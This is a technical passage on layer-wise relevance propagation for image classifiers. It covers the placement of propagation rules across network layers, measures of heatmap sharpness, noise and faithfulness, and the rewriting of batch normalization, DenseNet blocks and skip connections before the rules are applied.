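The gamma rule is then applied twelve times, once in each layer from 13 down to 2. A neuron in layer 13 has 4,608 inputs, from nine positions and 512 detectors, and a neuron in layer 2 has 576. With gamma at 0.25, a negative contribution counts for 80% as much as a positive one of the same size. This nearly halved the example neuron's absolute relevance.

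In layer 1, each neuron has 27 inputs, the three colour values of nine pixels. The box rule divides the neuron's relevance among these inputs, using the bounds the user supplied for the normalized pixel values. Summing the relevance over the three colour channels then gives one value per pixel.

Montavon's scheme differs most from EpsilonGammaBox in layers 8 to 13, where its epsilon is large enough to filter. A neuron whose total equals the root mean square of its layer passes on 80% of its relevance, so six layers of such neurons would pass on only 26%. EpsilonGammaBox loses almost no relevance except to biases, but it lacks the filtering that the middle layers are argued to need. Gamma conserves relevance, so the 783 faint neurons in the tower-window example would still pass down a total relevance of 78.3.

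Montavon reports that his heatmap highlights the outline of the castle and shows a traffic sign and part of a roof in blue. He judged this by eye on one photograph, and he doesn't show an EpsilonGammaBox heatmap of the same image.

### Conflicting accounts of where gamma belongs

Two texts from 2026 appear to put gamma at the other end of the network, near the output. Sarpong and Commey write that gamma is "used for the upper layers of deep classifiers" and give no reason. Anders and colleagues, citing the 2019 overview, say that people most often use it for convolutional layers close to the output.

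The overview lists gamma, alpha-beta and the flat rule for lower layers. Montavon's code also applies gamma to layers 2 to 7 of VGG-16 and, in a small network for handwritten digits, to the layer directly above the one that uses the box rule. Andéol and colleagues, who devised the generalized gamma rule, set gamma to 0.25 in the lower half of their network and to zero in the upper half.

Anders and colleagues' reasoning also fits the lower layers. They start from concepts formed in lower layers and say that gamma spreads relevance over a feature instead of picking out single pixels. Layers near the output don't resolve single pixels. Positions in layer 13 of VGG-16 are 16 pixels apart, so a rule there determines which region and which detector get relevance, and the layers below determine how that relevance is divided among the region's pixels. Using gamma in the upper layers would also work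 against the first premise, because it makes the explanations of "cat" and "dog" more alike.

Neither text explains the discrepancy, but there are two plausible sources. First, EpsilonGammaBox uses gamma in every convolutional layer except the first, including those close to the output, so the statement by Anders and colleagues is true of part of their own preset. Second, "upper" can also mean everything above the input layer. Anders and colleagues seem to use it this way when they assign z-plus to the "upper parts" of a network, where activations are positive, which in a ReLU network is true of every layer but the first.

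In the four-zone scheme, gamma belongs in the lower layers. Following the 2026 wording literally and using gamma only near the output would lose its smoothing effect in the layers where the argument for it applies.

### Networks where "upper" and "dense" come apart

Zennit's presets assign rules by layer type, while the four-zone argument is based on a layer's position in the network. In VGG-16, the two criteria nearly agree at the top because the upper layers are the dense ones. Many other networks have no stack of dense layers, so the criteria may lead to different rules for their upper layers.

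ResNet-50, a residual network, has 53 convolutional layers and a single dense layer at the end, so EpsilonGammaBox uses epsilon once, the box rule once and gamma 52 times. The dense layer receives 2,048 values, about two per class, each the average of one detector over all positions. In the smaller ResNet-18 it receives 512, or one for every two classes. If sharing neurons between classes is a reason to use LRP-0 in the dense layers of VGG-16, it is equally a reason to use it in the last convolutional layers of a ResNet, where EpsilonGammaBox uses gamma. EpsilonPlus departs even further from LRP-0 in those layers, because its z-plus rule gives opposing inputs no relevance.

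A composite that follows the argument would use LRP-0 or a small epsilon in the dense layer and some of the convolutional layers below it, then switch to gamma further down. The argument doesn't determine where to switch. VGG-16 has an obvious boundary between dense and convolutional layers, but in a ResNet the user has to choose a switching point and test it. A ResNet also needs a canonizer, which rewrites the network so that the rules apply to its skip connections and batch normalization.

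A layer's type can depend on how the network is implemented. Montavon converts the dense layers of VGG-16 into equivalent convolutional layers before explaining the prediction. His own scheme assigns rules by layer position, so the conversion doesn't affect which rules it uses. But EpsilonGammaBox would treat the converted layers as convolutional and use gamma in all fifteen layers above the first. It would therefore produce different heatmaps for the two versions of the network, even though their outputs are the same.

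In networks made up only of dense layers, EpsilonGammaBox amounts to LRP-0 above the first layer. Montavon's digit network has three dense layers, and he uses the box rule for the bottom one, gamma at 0.1 for the middle one and epsilon at a tenth of the RMS for the top one. He writes that the top layer gets LRP-0, but the code stores that setting for a fourth layer of weights, which the network doesn't have.

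Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also consist mostly of dense layers. A transformer for images may have one convolutional layer, which cuts the picture into patches. EpsilonPlus would then use z-plus in that layer and a rule very close to LRP-0 in all the other layers with weights. This is nearly the same as using one rule throughout, which composites are supposed to replace. Transformers also multiply activations by one another, and Zennit uses the ordinary gradient for any layer without an applicable rule. *AttnLRP* (2024) points out that all previous attempts to apply LRP to transformers had reused the standard rules. It argues that the strength of a rule-based method is that one can write new rules for new operations.

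### What software supports

Anders and colleagues compare five Python packages for explaining neural networks. Their findings on LRP are:

| Package | Built on | LRP rules | Different rules for different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | PyTorch | All common rules, and custom ones | Presets and custom assignments |
| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow and Keras | All common rules | Presets; custom assignments take considerable work |
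| Captum | PyTorch | Epsilon only | No |
| DeepExplain | TensorFlow and Keras | Epsilon only | No |
| TorchRay | PyTorch | z-plus, in the form of Excitation Backprop | No |

They add that DeepExplain has not been maintained since August 2020 and TorchRay since October 2019. The older LRP Toolbox, which implemented the recommended rules for Caffe, Matlab and Python, is no longer actively maintained either. That leaves Zennit for PyTorch and iNNvestigate for TensorFlow. Of the packages compared, only Zennit includes canonizers.

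Anders and colleagues develop Zennit, so they are comparing their own tool with its competitors. Their assessment of Captum matters most because Captum is closely integrated with PyTorch and offers many other explanation methods. Before ruling Captum out, users should check their version's documentation, particularly for a way to attach a rule to an individual layer. That would let them build a composite by hand, even without presets.

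In Zennit, a user can assign rules by layer type, by layer name, or by type with an exception for the first layer. Only assignment by name can reproduce the four-zone scheme or set a switching point inside a ResNet. A user can also modify a preset. An example in Zennit replaces the box rule in EpsilonGammaBox with the flat rule and uses z-plus in the dense layers. The user's entries go before the preset's, and each layer gets the first rule that matches it. The modified preset still requires bounds for the box rule, although it no longer uses them.

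The order of the entries matters because each layer gets the rule from the first entry it matches. Zennit's "Linear" type is easy to confuse with PyTorch's, which covers only dense layers, but Zennit's also covers convolutional layers. If an entry that assigns epsilon to Zennit's "Linear" comes first, every convolutional layer gets epsilon too, and the composite applies one rule uniformly.

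## Sharpness, noise and faithfulness in a heatmap

People often justify a rule or a composite by comparing heatmaps by eye. One heatmap may look better than another because it is sharper, has less noise, or is more faithful to what the network did. These properties are easy to confuse, and a rule that improves one can worsen another. For example, using z-plus in every layer removes most of the noise, but the resulting heatmaps hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain.

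### What the terms mean

A heatmap can be sharp in two senses. It is fine-grained if it shows detail at the scale of single pixels, and coarse if it shows only regions. It is concentrated if a few pixels hold most of the relevance, and spread out if many pixels share it. The flat rule's rough patch over an animal is coarse but fairly concentrated. An LRP-0 heatmap with red and blue dots all over the photograph is fine-grained but spread out.

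Noise is variation in the heatmap that doesn't correspond to anything the network uses. It can appear between neighbouring pixels, or between the heatmaps of two photographs that look the same and get the same score. Fine detail isn't necessarily noise. If a network recognizes a tiger cat by its fur, the relevance should change from stripe to stripe.

Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the network used. A faithful heatmap can look wrong. One network recognized aeroplanes partly by the blue padding around the picture, so a faithful heatmap for it would highlight the padding.

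### How to measure them

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, scored LRP heatmaps with a set of measures that are now common. For concentration they use sparseness, a version of the Gini index that economists apply to incomes. Sort the absolute relevances of the d pixels from smallest to largest, v_1 to v_d, and call their sum V. Then

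sparseness = 1 − 2 Σ_k (v_k / V) · (d − k + 1/2) / d

The result is 0 if all pixels have equal relevance and close to 1 if one pixel has all of it. For the example neuron's three shares, it is 0.10 under LRP-0 and 0.33 under z-plus. Shuffling the pixels doesn't change the result, so sparseness doesn't show whether a heatmap is fine or coarse.

Average sensitivity measures noise between nearly identical images. One adds a little random noise δ to the image M times and averages the size of the change in the heatmap R:

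average sensitivity = (1/M) Σ_m ‖R(x + δ_m) − R(x)‖

Region perturbation tests faithfulness by damaging the image. One replaces its regions one after another, most relevant first, with something uninformative such as a blurred copy, and records the class score after each step. The area over the perturbation curve (AoPC) is the average drop in the score over L steps:

AoPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), with k from 0 to L

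Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. If the score falls from 10 to 6, 4 and 3, the AoPC is 4.25. If it falls from 10 to 9, 7 and 3, the AoPC is 2.75, because the heatmap ranked the important regions too low. Pixel flipping is the same test with single pixels.

This test depends only on the ranking of the inputs. The rules for hidden layers all rank the example neuron's first two inputs above the third, so they get the same AoPC on that neuron, which is 0.75 if one replaces inputs with zero.

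That changes if one ranks inputs by absolute relevance, as *MambaLIFT* (2026) does in its tests on an image network. LRP-0 gives the third input −3, the largest absolute value, so that input is removed first. The neuron's output then rises from 1 to 4, and the AoPC is −0.75. The z-plus rule gives the third input zero relevance, and its AoPC stays at 0.75. Ranking by absolute relevance penalizes LRP-0 for correctly identifying an input that lowered the output. Negative logits need a further adjustment, so *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), which explains networks that read brain signals, multiplies each relevance by the sign of the output before ranking.

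The replacement also affects the result. *MambaLIFT* chose the average colour in advance as its main replacement and repeated the test with blurring. Both produce images unlike those the network was trained on, which alone may lower its score.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, avoided altered images by measuring whether the relevance lies where it should. They define two scores relative to a mask that marks the K correct pixels:

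mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / total relevance

rank accuracy = number of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask / K

Mass accuracy requires a heatmap without negative values. If the relevance adds up to 5 inside the mask and −4 outside, the total is 1 and the "accuracy" is 5.

The mask also has to cover what the network actually uses. In ordinary photographs it may not, since a network can recognize sheep by the green hills behind them. Arras and colleagues therefore used computer-generated scenes of simple objects on a uniform grey surface, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Their benchmark has 10,000 images and about 140,000 questions. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) takes a similar approach with graphs. It runs the epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta rules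 on one fixed model and synthetic data, so differences can come only from the rule.

The random-logit test measures class sensitivity by computing the similarity between an image's heatmap for the correct class and its heatmap for a randomly chosen other class. The usual similarity score is SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches and equals 1 for identical heatmaps. A lower score means higher class sensitivity.

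Each measure has a blind spot:

| Measure | Better if | A useless heatmap that could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | High | All relevance on one random pixel |
| Average sensitivity | Low | The same picture for every input |
| AoPC | High | Pixels whose replacement confuses the network, though it hadn't used them |
| Mass and rank accuracy | High | A spot in the centre, if the objects are usually there |
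| Random-logit test | Low | Fresh random numbers for each class |

### How rules change the amount of noise

The total absolute relevance that a neuron passes down shows how much its positive and negative shares exceed the net amount. For the example neuron, with a relevance of 1, the totals are:

| Rule | Total absolute relevance | Net relevance | Absolute total after ten layers at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
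| LRP-0 | 7 | 1 | 282,475,249 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Epsilon 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | about 276,000 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 3 | 1 | 59,049 |
| z-plus | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The epsilon rule lowers the absolute total only by dropping relevance.

The last column assumes that every neuron resembles the example neuron and that shares from different neurons never cancel. In practice, many cancel, so these figures are upper bounds. Large opposing shares cause noise when a tiny change to the image upsets the balance between them, but they aren't noise in themselves, because a network can have strong evidence on both sides.

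Suppose neurons A, B and C share three inputs. The inputs contribute 2, 2 and −3 to A, and −3, 2 and 2 to B, so each has an output of 1. They contribute 2, −4 and very slightly more than 2 to C, so C is barely active. The class score is the sum of the three outputs, which is practically 2. Under LRP-0, the neurons pass down shares with a total absolute value of 22, but these largely cancel, and the inputs end up with relevances of 1, 0 and 1. A slight change to the image now switches C off. The score stays at 2, but the heatmap changes completely:

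| Rule | Relevances with C barely on | Relevances with C off |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1, 0, 1 | −1, 4, −1 |
| Gamma 0.25 | −0.25, 2.5, −0.25 | Same |
| Epsilon 1 | −0.5, 2, −0.5 | Same |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0, 2, 0 | Same |
| z-plus | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | Same |

C's relevance is close to zero, and only LRP-0 still passes large shares of relevance down from it. In the first column these shares cancel out, so the heatmap doesn't look noisy.

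Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) measured this instability on VGG-16 in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5%, at least thirteen times as much as the heatmaps from the other rules they tested, which changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. They also note that the heatmap from any of these rules can change abruptly when a different activation becomes the largest in a max-pooling patch, so none of the rules removes the instability entirely.

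For whole networks, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derived limits on how large the relevances can get. Starting from a relevance of 1, the positive relevances under the alpha-beta rule add up to at most

2^(t−1) · α^t

after t layers. For alpha 2 and ten layers, this is 524,288. Following positive and negative relevance separately from layer to layer gives a tighter limit, 29,525 for the positive part and 29,524 for the negative part, which together make the 59,049 in the table. With beta at zero, the total stays between 0 and 1. None of these limits depends on the network's weights, whereas the corresponding limit for the gradient grows with them. Their limit for the gamma rule requires a gamma above 1, so it doesn't cover the usual 0.25.

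A less noisy heatmap isn't necessarily more faithful. *HiLRP* (2026), which applies LRP to image transformers, says that heatmaps are noisy at the pixel level when gamma is zero, and that raising gamma cleans them but biases them toward positive evidence. It treats this as a trade-off between "visual quality" and "sign balance" that doesn't affect validity, because relevance is conserved at every gamma. But conservation is a weak standard of validity, since even the misleading absolute-value split conserves relevance.

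### Clean heatmaps that ignore the class

Most photographs in ImageNet show one main object. Any method that traces strongly active neurons back to the pixels would probably highlight that object, so a heatmap that highlights it may not explain the class. One way to check is to compute a heatmap for another class on the same photograph and compare the two.

The results of Pahde and colleagues show that location can be misleading. On a canonized VGG-16, Excitation Backprop (z-plus in every layer) and the EpsilonPlus composite both had a rank accuracy of 0.71, so they placed relevance on the object equally well. But in the random-logit test, the heatmaps for different classes had a similarity of 1.00 under Excitation Backprop and 0.54 under EpsilonPlus.

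*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why z-plus heatmaps for different classes can look almost the same. In its clearest example, a picture of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" are almost identical. Z-plus never passes on a negative fraction, so each layer averages away some of the difference between two starting points.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 3/4 of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 1/4 to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left neuron, the left-right split one layer down is 0.75 to 0.25, and if it starts on the right, the split is 0.25 to 0.75. Each layer halves the difference between the two neurons, so after ten layers both starting points give an even split to within a thousandth. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such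 layers turns any starting relevance into the same pattern, differing only in overall size.

They confirmed it by feeding random relevances into the top of trained networks. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the relevance patterns became nearly parallel as they moved down the network for every method tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares activations with those for a reference input. They also ran a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, which replaces the network's weights with random ones from the output downward. This makes the network's outputs meaningless, so the heatmaps should change. For the converging methods, the heatmaps stayed almost the same even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers.

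LRP-0 avoids this convergence because it has negative shares. If the two neurons passed on fractions of 1.5 and −0.5, the gap between the starting points would double at every layer instead of halving. The large opposing shares that make LRP-0 noisy also keep the heatmaps for different classes distinct. A few negative shares aren't enough, since alpha 2, beta 1 also converged in these tests, and settings high enough to prevent convergence made the heatmaps noisy. A composite with LRP-0 in the dense layers and alpha-beta below helped on VGG-16, but the dense layers mostly strengthened or weakened whole areas and couldn't change the detail. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the convergence remained.

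In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, responded to the use of randomized weights as a test. They started from contradictory test results. LRP variants did worse than gradient methods in tests that randomized the weights, but clearly better in tests that replaced the 30 most relevant regions of each image with blurred patches.

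Their first objection is to the similarity score. SSIM contains the covariance of the two heatmaps, which is zero on average when the heatmaps are unrelated noise. Pure noise therefore scores very well on the test, and noisy gradient methods benefit from the same effect.

They also argue that randomizing the upper layers should change a faithful heatmap only partly, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of lake, the lake remains irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. For example, one of two equally large groups of activations might be ten times as strong as the other. If both get random weights and the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In a residual network, skip connections carry information past the randomized layer. When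 Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap would not be expected to change much.

Binder and colleagues object to ranking methods by how much randomization changes their heatmaps. They accept the randomization test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the explanation changes at all.

The evidence against using z-plus in every layer still holds, because most of it doesn't depend on randomized weights. The random-logit test and the test with random relevances both use the trained network. Noise can't explain the result either, since noise lowers SSIM and these scores were close to 1. Good region perturbation scores don't counter this evidence, because if a photograph contains only one object, a heatmap that highlights it can score well no matter which class it is supposed to explain.

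Heatmaps for different classes can be somewhat similar without the method being at fault. Arras and colleagues point out that an image classifier detects the same features for every class and weighs them differently only in its last layer. Pahde and colleagues found that heatmaps focused more tightly on the object can become more alike across classes, and they advise caution with such scores. But neither reason explains why random relevances at the top would lead to the same heatmap.

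*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets heatmaps of this kind as showing the input information that the network used in its decision, not as scores for the inputs. If so, they may help find which parts of an image the network processes, but one can't rely on them to show which pixels counted for a cat and which for a dog. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed modified backpropagation among the choices that commonly lead to failed sanity checks.

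### Recent comparisons by perturbation

The most faithful combination of rules can differ between networks. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used perturbation tests to choose the most faithful combination for each of three networks that analyse gene activity in cells. The chosen combination included the epsilon rule for two of the networks but not for the third.

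Gibaru and Nyiri compared LRP-0, z-plus, alpha-beta and two rules of their own on VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden activations can be negative. They scored each rule by the area between two curves, one from removing the most relevant regions first and the other from removing the least relevant first. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, one of their own rules scored best. It sets alpha separately for each neuron, as the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and sends the remaining fraction of the relevance to the opposing inputs.

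That fraction is positive. If the example neuron were half as active as the strongest neuron in its layer, its inputs would get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the largest positive share would go to the only input that lowered the output. Surprisingly, this rule scored highest for faithfulness. One possible reason is that an input that lowers a neuron's output doesn't necessarily lower the class score, particularly if activations can be negative. Another is that the test depends only on how the heatmap ranks regions, so a rule can do well by finding regions that matter even if it misjudges the role of single inputs. The rule's inventors ran this comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

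### Display choices that change the picture

The backward pass gives every pixel three relevance values, one per colour channel, which must be combined into one for a heatmap. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this, so they tried ten ways and reported the best result for each method and measure. This shows each method with the combination that suits it best, but two methods in the same comparison may have had their channels combined differently.

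Take one pixel with relevances of 3, −2 and −1 in its red, green and blue channels, and another with 1, 1 and 1:

| Way of combining the channels | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 3 |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of squared positive values | 9 | 3 |

The first pixel is invisible in one heatmap and the strongest in the other two. Pahde and colleagues used the sum for photographs and the squared positive values for the computer-generated scenes, so their scores on the two datasets aren't directly comparable. Only the sum leaves the pixels' total relevance unchanged.

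Dropping negative values can erase the difference between rules. The example neuron's shares under LRP-0 are 2, 2 and −3. Setting the negative share to zero and dividing by the largest remaining value gives 1, 1 and 0. The epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules all give the same values after these two steps. A reader who sees only positive relevance could therefore mistake one rule's heatmap for another's, and would miss the cancellation that distinguishes them.

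Scaling affects how concentrated a heatmap looks. Suppose four pixels have relevances of 10, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing by the largest value gives one bright pixel and three faint ones at 0.1. Capping the values at 2 before dividing raises the faint pixels to 0.5, so the map looks spread out. Squaring the values instead lowers the faint pixels to 0.01, so the map looks sharp. Squaring also raises the measured sparseness from 0.52 to 0.72, although neither the network nor the propagation rule has changed.

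In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) object to heatmaps because their appearance depends on settings such as scaling. Nyiri and Gibaru instead show the most relevant 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of pixels. This makes the picture independent of scaling but discards the strength of the relevance. A 5% mask always covers 5% of the pixels, whether they hold nearly all the relevance or are each only slightly more relevant than the rest.

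Removing the sign can even reverse a test's outcome. Binder and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one, failed the check with randomized weights when the comparison used absolute values. It passed when Sundararajan and Taly repeated the check with signed values.

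## Rewriting batch normalization, skip connections and pooling before applying the rules

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still get different LRP heatmaps, because the rules apply to layers and different layers can compute the same function. Plain VGG-16 contains only the few kinds of layer that the rules were written for, but newer image networks also normalize, add and multiply activations. Before choosing a rule for such a network, one has to decide what counts as a layer.

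### One function, two heatmaps

Suppose a network has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, both equal to 1. Its lower layer computes h_1 = x_1 + x_2 and h_2 = x_1, and its upper layer computes h_1 − h_2. The first input cancels, so the output is always x_2. A single-layer network with weights 0 and 1 computes the same function.

In the one-layer network, z-plus gives all the relevance to x_2. In the two-layer network, it first gives all the relevance to h_1, because h_2 contributes negatively. It then splits that relevance equally between x_1 and x_2, even though x_1 can't affect the output.

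LRP-0 gives 0 and 1 for both networks. In the two-layer version, x_1 gets 1 from h_1 and −1 from h_2, which sum to 0. For ReLU networks in general, LRP-0 in every layer equals Gradient × Input, which depends only on the function the network computes. The other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently or dampen small totals, so their results depend on whether opposing contributions are combined within one layer or in separate layers.

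The missing property is called implementation invariance. Zennit's documentation notes that LRP lacks it and also gives consecutive linear layers as an example. Pahde and colleagues say this violates an axiom that explanations should satisfy. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) treats it as useful, because if the heatmap depends on how the network is built, one can rebuild the network in a form that suits the rules.

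Canonization means rewriting a network in this way without changing its outputs. In Zennit, a canonizer changes the model while a composite is active and restores it afterwards. Saving the model's parameters before it is restored stores the rewritten version.

### Merging batch normalization into the layer before it

Batch normalization standardizes each neuron's total. During training it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of examples, but afterwards it uses fixed values. For a total y, a trained normalization layer computes

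N(y) = s · (y − m) / d + t

where m is the stored mean, d the stored deviation, and s and t a scale and a shift learned in training. All four are constants, so the layer only multiplies y by s/d and adds a constant.

If the normalization directly follows a dense or convolutional layer, one can substitute that layer's formula for y:

N(Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j) = Σ_i a_i · (s_j w_ij / d_j) + s_j (b_j − m_j) / d_j + t_j

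This has the form of a single linear layer with new weights and a new bias:

w'_ij = s_j w_ij / d_j

b'_j = s_j (b_j − m_j) / d_j + t_j

For example, let a layer with one input compute y = 2x + 1, and let the normalization have mean 5, deviation 2, scale 3 and shift 1. The merged layer is

3 · (2x + 1 − 5) / 2 + 1 = 3x − 5

At x = 3, y is 7 and the output is 4 in both versions. The next table shows how much relevance reaches x from a starting relevance of 1. "Separate layer" means applying the rule first to the normalization, written as 1.5y − 6.5, and then to 2x + 1. "Bypassed" means passing relevance through the normalization unchanged. "Plain gradient" means multiplying the relevance by the normalization's slope, 1.5.

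| Rule | Merged | Separate layer | Bypassed | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| Epsilon 0.25 | 2.12 | 2.04 | 0.83 | 1.24 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 2 | 3.43 | 1.71 | 2.57 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.29 |

LRP-0 gives x a share of 9/4 whether or not the layers are merged. The z-plus rule gives x a share of 6/7 before merging and 1 after. Before merging, the other 1/7 goes to the first layer's bias of 1, even though the normalization subtracts more than this bias adds. Merging combines the bias with the normalization's constant into a single bias of −5, so no positive bias is left to absorb relevance.

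The largest gap is under alpha 2, beta 1. The first layer has no negative contribution at x = 3, so the rule doubles the relevance there, as it does for any neuron whose contributions are all positive. Merging adds a negative constant to the layer, and this constant receives the offsetting share of −1.

Software often produces the results in the last two columns. Zennit uses the ordinary gradient for any layer without a rule, and its presets don't list one for batch normalization. If a user forgets the canonizer, Zennit therefore multiplies each neuron's relevance by s/d, which does not conserve relevance. Bypassing avoids this multiplication but ignores the sign of the scale. If the scale in the example were −3 and the shift 10, the merged layer would be −3x + 16, and x would lower the output. Bypassing would still give x a positive share of 6/7, while LRP-0 on the merged layer would give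 it −9/7.

The normalization can also stay a separate layer with its own rule. With LRP-0 or a tiny epsilon on the normalization and z-plus on the layer below it, x gets a share of 2.25. The normalization's contributions of 10.5 and −6.5 partly cancel, so its input receives 2.6 times the relevance of its output, and z-plus further down can't undo that. Merging the two layers applies z-plus to them as a single step, which keeps x's share at 1.

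### What can go wrong in the merge

After merging, Zennit turns the old normalization layer into the identity, which returns its input unchanged. Normalization layers add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, to prevent division by zero. The merged weights have to include this constant, and the leftover layer must not apply it again. *Densenet canonizations*, a proposed addition to Zennit on GitHub from 2022, corrected an earlier version that left the constant in place. With PyTorch's usual value of 0.00001, each leftover layer would shrink its input by about 0.0005%. This error is small, but the rewritten network would no longer be exactly equivalent to the original.

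Zennit finds neighbouring layers by the order in which the model's code defines them, which may differ from the order in which the network runs them. If so, the canonizer may merge a batch normalization layer into the wrong layer. Comparing the network's outputs on a few images before and after canonization would reveal the error, because the outputs should agree up to rounding.

Merging works only if the constants stay the same for every image. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) extends LRP to an older kind of normalization that scales an activation according to the activations around it. This scaling changes with the image, so no fixed set of weights can replace the layer. Binder and colleagues therefore treated the layer separately and evaluated their method on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten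 classes), ImageNet and MIT Places. Layer normalization in transformers raises the same difficulty because it computes its mean and standard deviation from the current input.

### Merging into the layer after it

Some networks normalize activations just before a linear layer. One can then merge in the other direction:

w'_ij = w_ij s_i / d_i

b'_j = b_j + Σ_i w_ij (t_i − s_i m_i / d_i)

Merging multiplies each weight by the scale of its input and adds each input's constant, times the original weight, to the bias. If the normalization from the example, 1.5y − 6.5, feeds a neuron with weight 2 and no bias, the merged neuron has weight 3 and bias −13.

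For a convolutional layer, this merge is exact only without padding. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros so that the filter can also be centred on the edge pixels. The original network adds these zeros after normalization, so they don't include the constant −6.5, but a merged bias would include it at those positions too.

Suppose a filter with weights 1, 2 and 1 moves along a row of values. Away from the edges, all three weights multiply normalized values, and the constants add up to −6.5 · 4 = −26. At the left edge, the first weight multiplies a padding zero, so the correct constant is −6.5 · 3 = −19.5. Using −26 everywhere would lower the output at the edge by 6.5, and the rewritten network would compute a different function.

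GitHub's proposal fixes this by adding a map of biases to the layer's output, with one value for each position, instead of a single number per filter. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele et al., 2020) derives the merge in both directions for dense and convolutional layers, but its convolutional formula has one bias per filter and no correction for padding.

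### DenseNet and the thresholded ReLU

In a DenseNet, each layer receives the concatenated outputs of all earlier layers in its block. A convolution's output therefore goes to several later layers, each of which normalizes it with its own mean, deviation, scale and shift. *How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision*, a GitHub discussion between a user and a developer of Zennit, explains that one can't merge these normalizations into the convolution in the usual way because a single set of weights can't match all of them.

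Merging forward also fails at first, because a ReLU sits between each normalization and the next convolution. The solution is to swap the two. For a positive scale, the normalized value is above zero exactly when y is above

θ = m − t d / s

One can therefore replace the ReLU by an activation function that stops at θ instead of zero, max(y, θ), and normalize afterwards. For a negative scale, the function is min(y, θ). The normalization then stands directly before the convolution and merges into it. With the constants from the example, θ is 13/3, or about 4.33:

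| Total y | Normalize, then ReLU | max(y, θ) | Then normalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |

The outputs agree in every row, but a neuron that used to output zero now outputs 4.33. If the next neuron has weight 2 and no bias, merging changes the weight to 3 and the bias to −13, so the first neuron contributes 13 and the bias cancels it. If another input also contributes 13 to the next neuron, z-plus now gives the first neuron half of the relevance instead of none. That relevance continues to the pixels unless the software blocks it at the threshold. LRP-0 also changes, because its equality with Gradient × Input relied on ordinary ReLUs.

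This suggests that canonization is more a choice between two imperfect forms of the network than a correction. The untreated DenseNet gives heatmaps with visible artifacts, and applying the epsilon rule to its normalization layers improves them only slightly, according to the Zennit developer in the discussion. Rewriting the network removes the artifacts but allows inactive neurons to receive relevance.

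At the end of a DenseNet, an average-pooling layer is between the last ReLU and the dense layer. Normalization and averaging give the same result in either order. For example, the average of N(7) = 4 and N(5) = 1 is 2.5, and N applied to the average of 7 and 5 is also 2.5. One can therefore move the normalization past the pooling layer and merge it into the dense layer.

Even then, the canonical form isn't unique. Inside a DenseNet block, some normalizations directly follow a convolution and precede a ReLU, so one can merge them backward, or forward using the threshold. The proposal on GitHub includes a canonizer for each order. Both preserve the network's function and remove the artifacts, but they produce different heatmaps. According to the proposal, merging backward first seems to score better.

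### Splitting relevance at a skip connection

Each block of a residual network adds the output of its skip connection to the output of a main branch, which applies several convolutions. At each position, the sum is h_m + h_s, where h_m is the main branch's value and h_s is the skip connection's value.

An addition is a neuron with two inputs and weights of 1, so LRP-0 applies directly:

R_s = h_s / (h_s + h_m) · R

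R_m = h_m / (h_s + h_m) · R

Zennit uses this proportional split in its LRP presets. The relevance at the block's input is the sum of the relevances from the two branches, as in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*.

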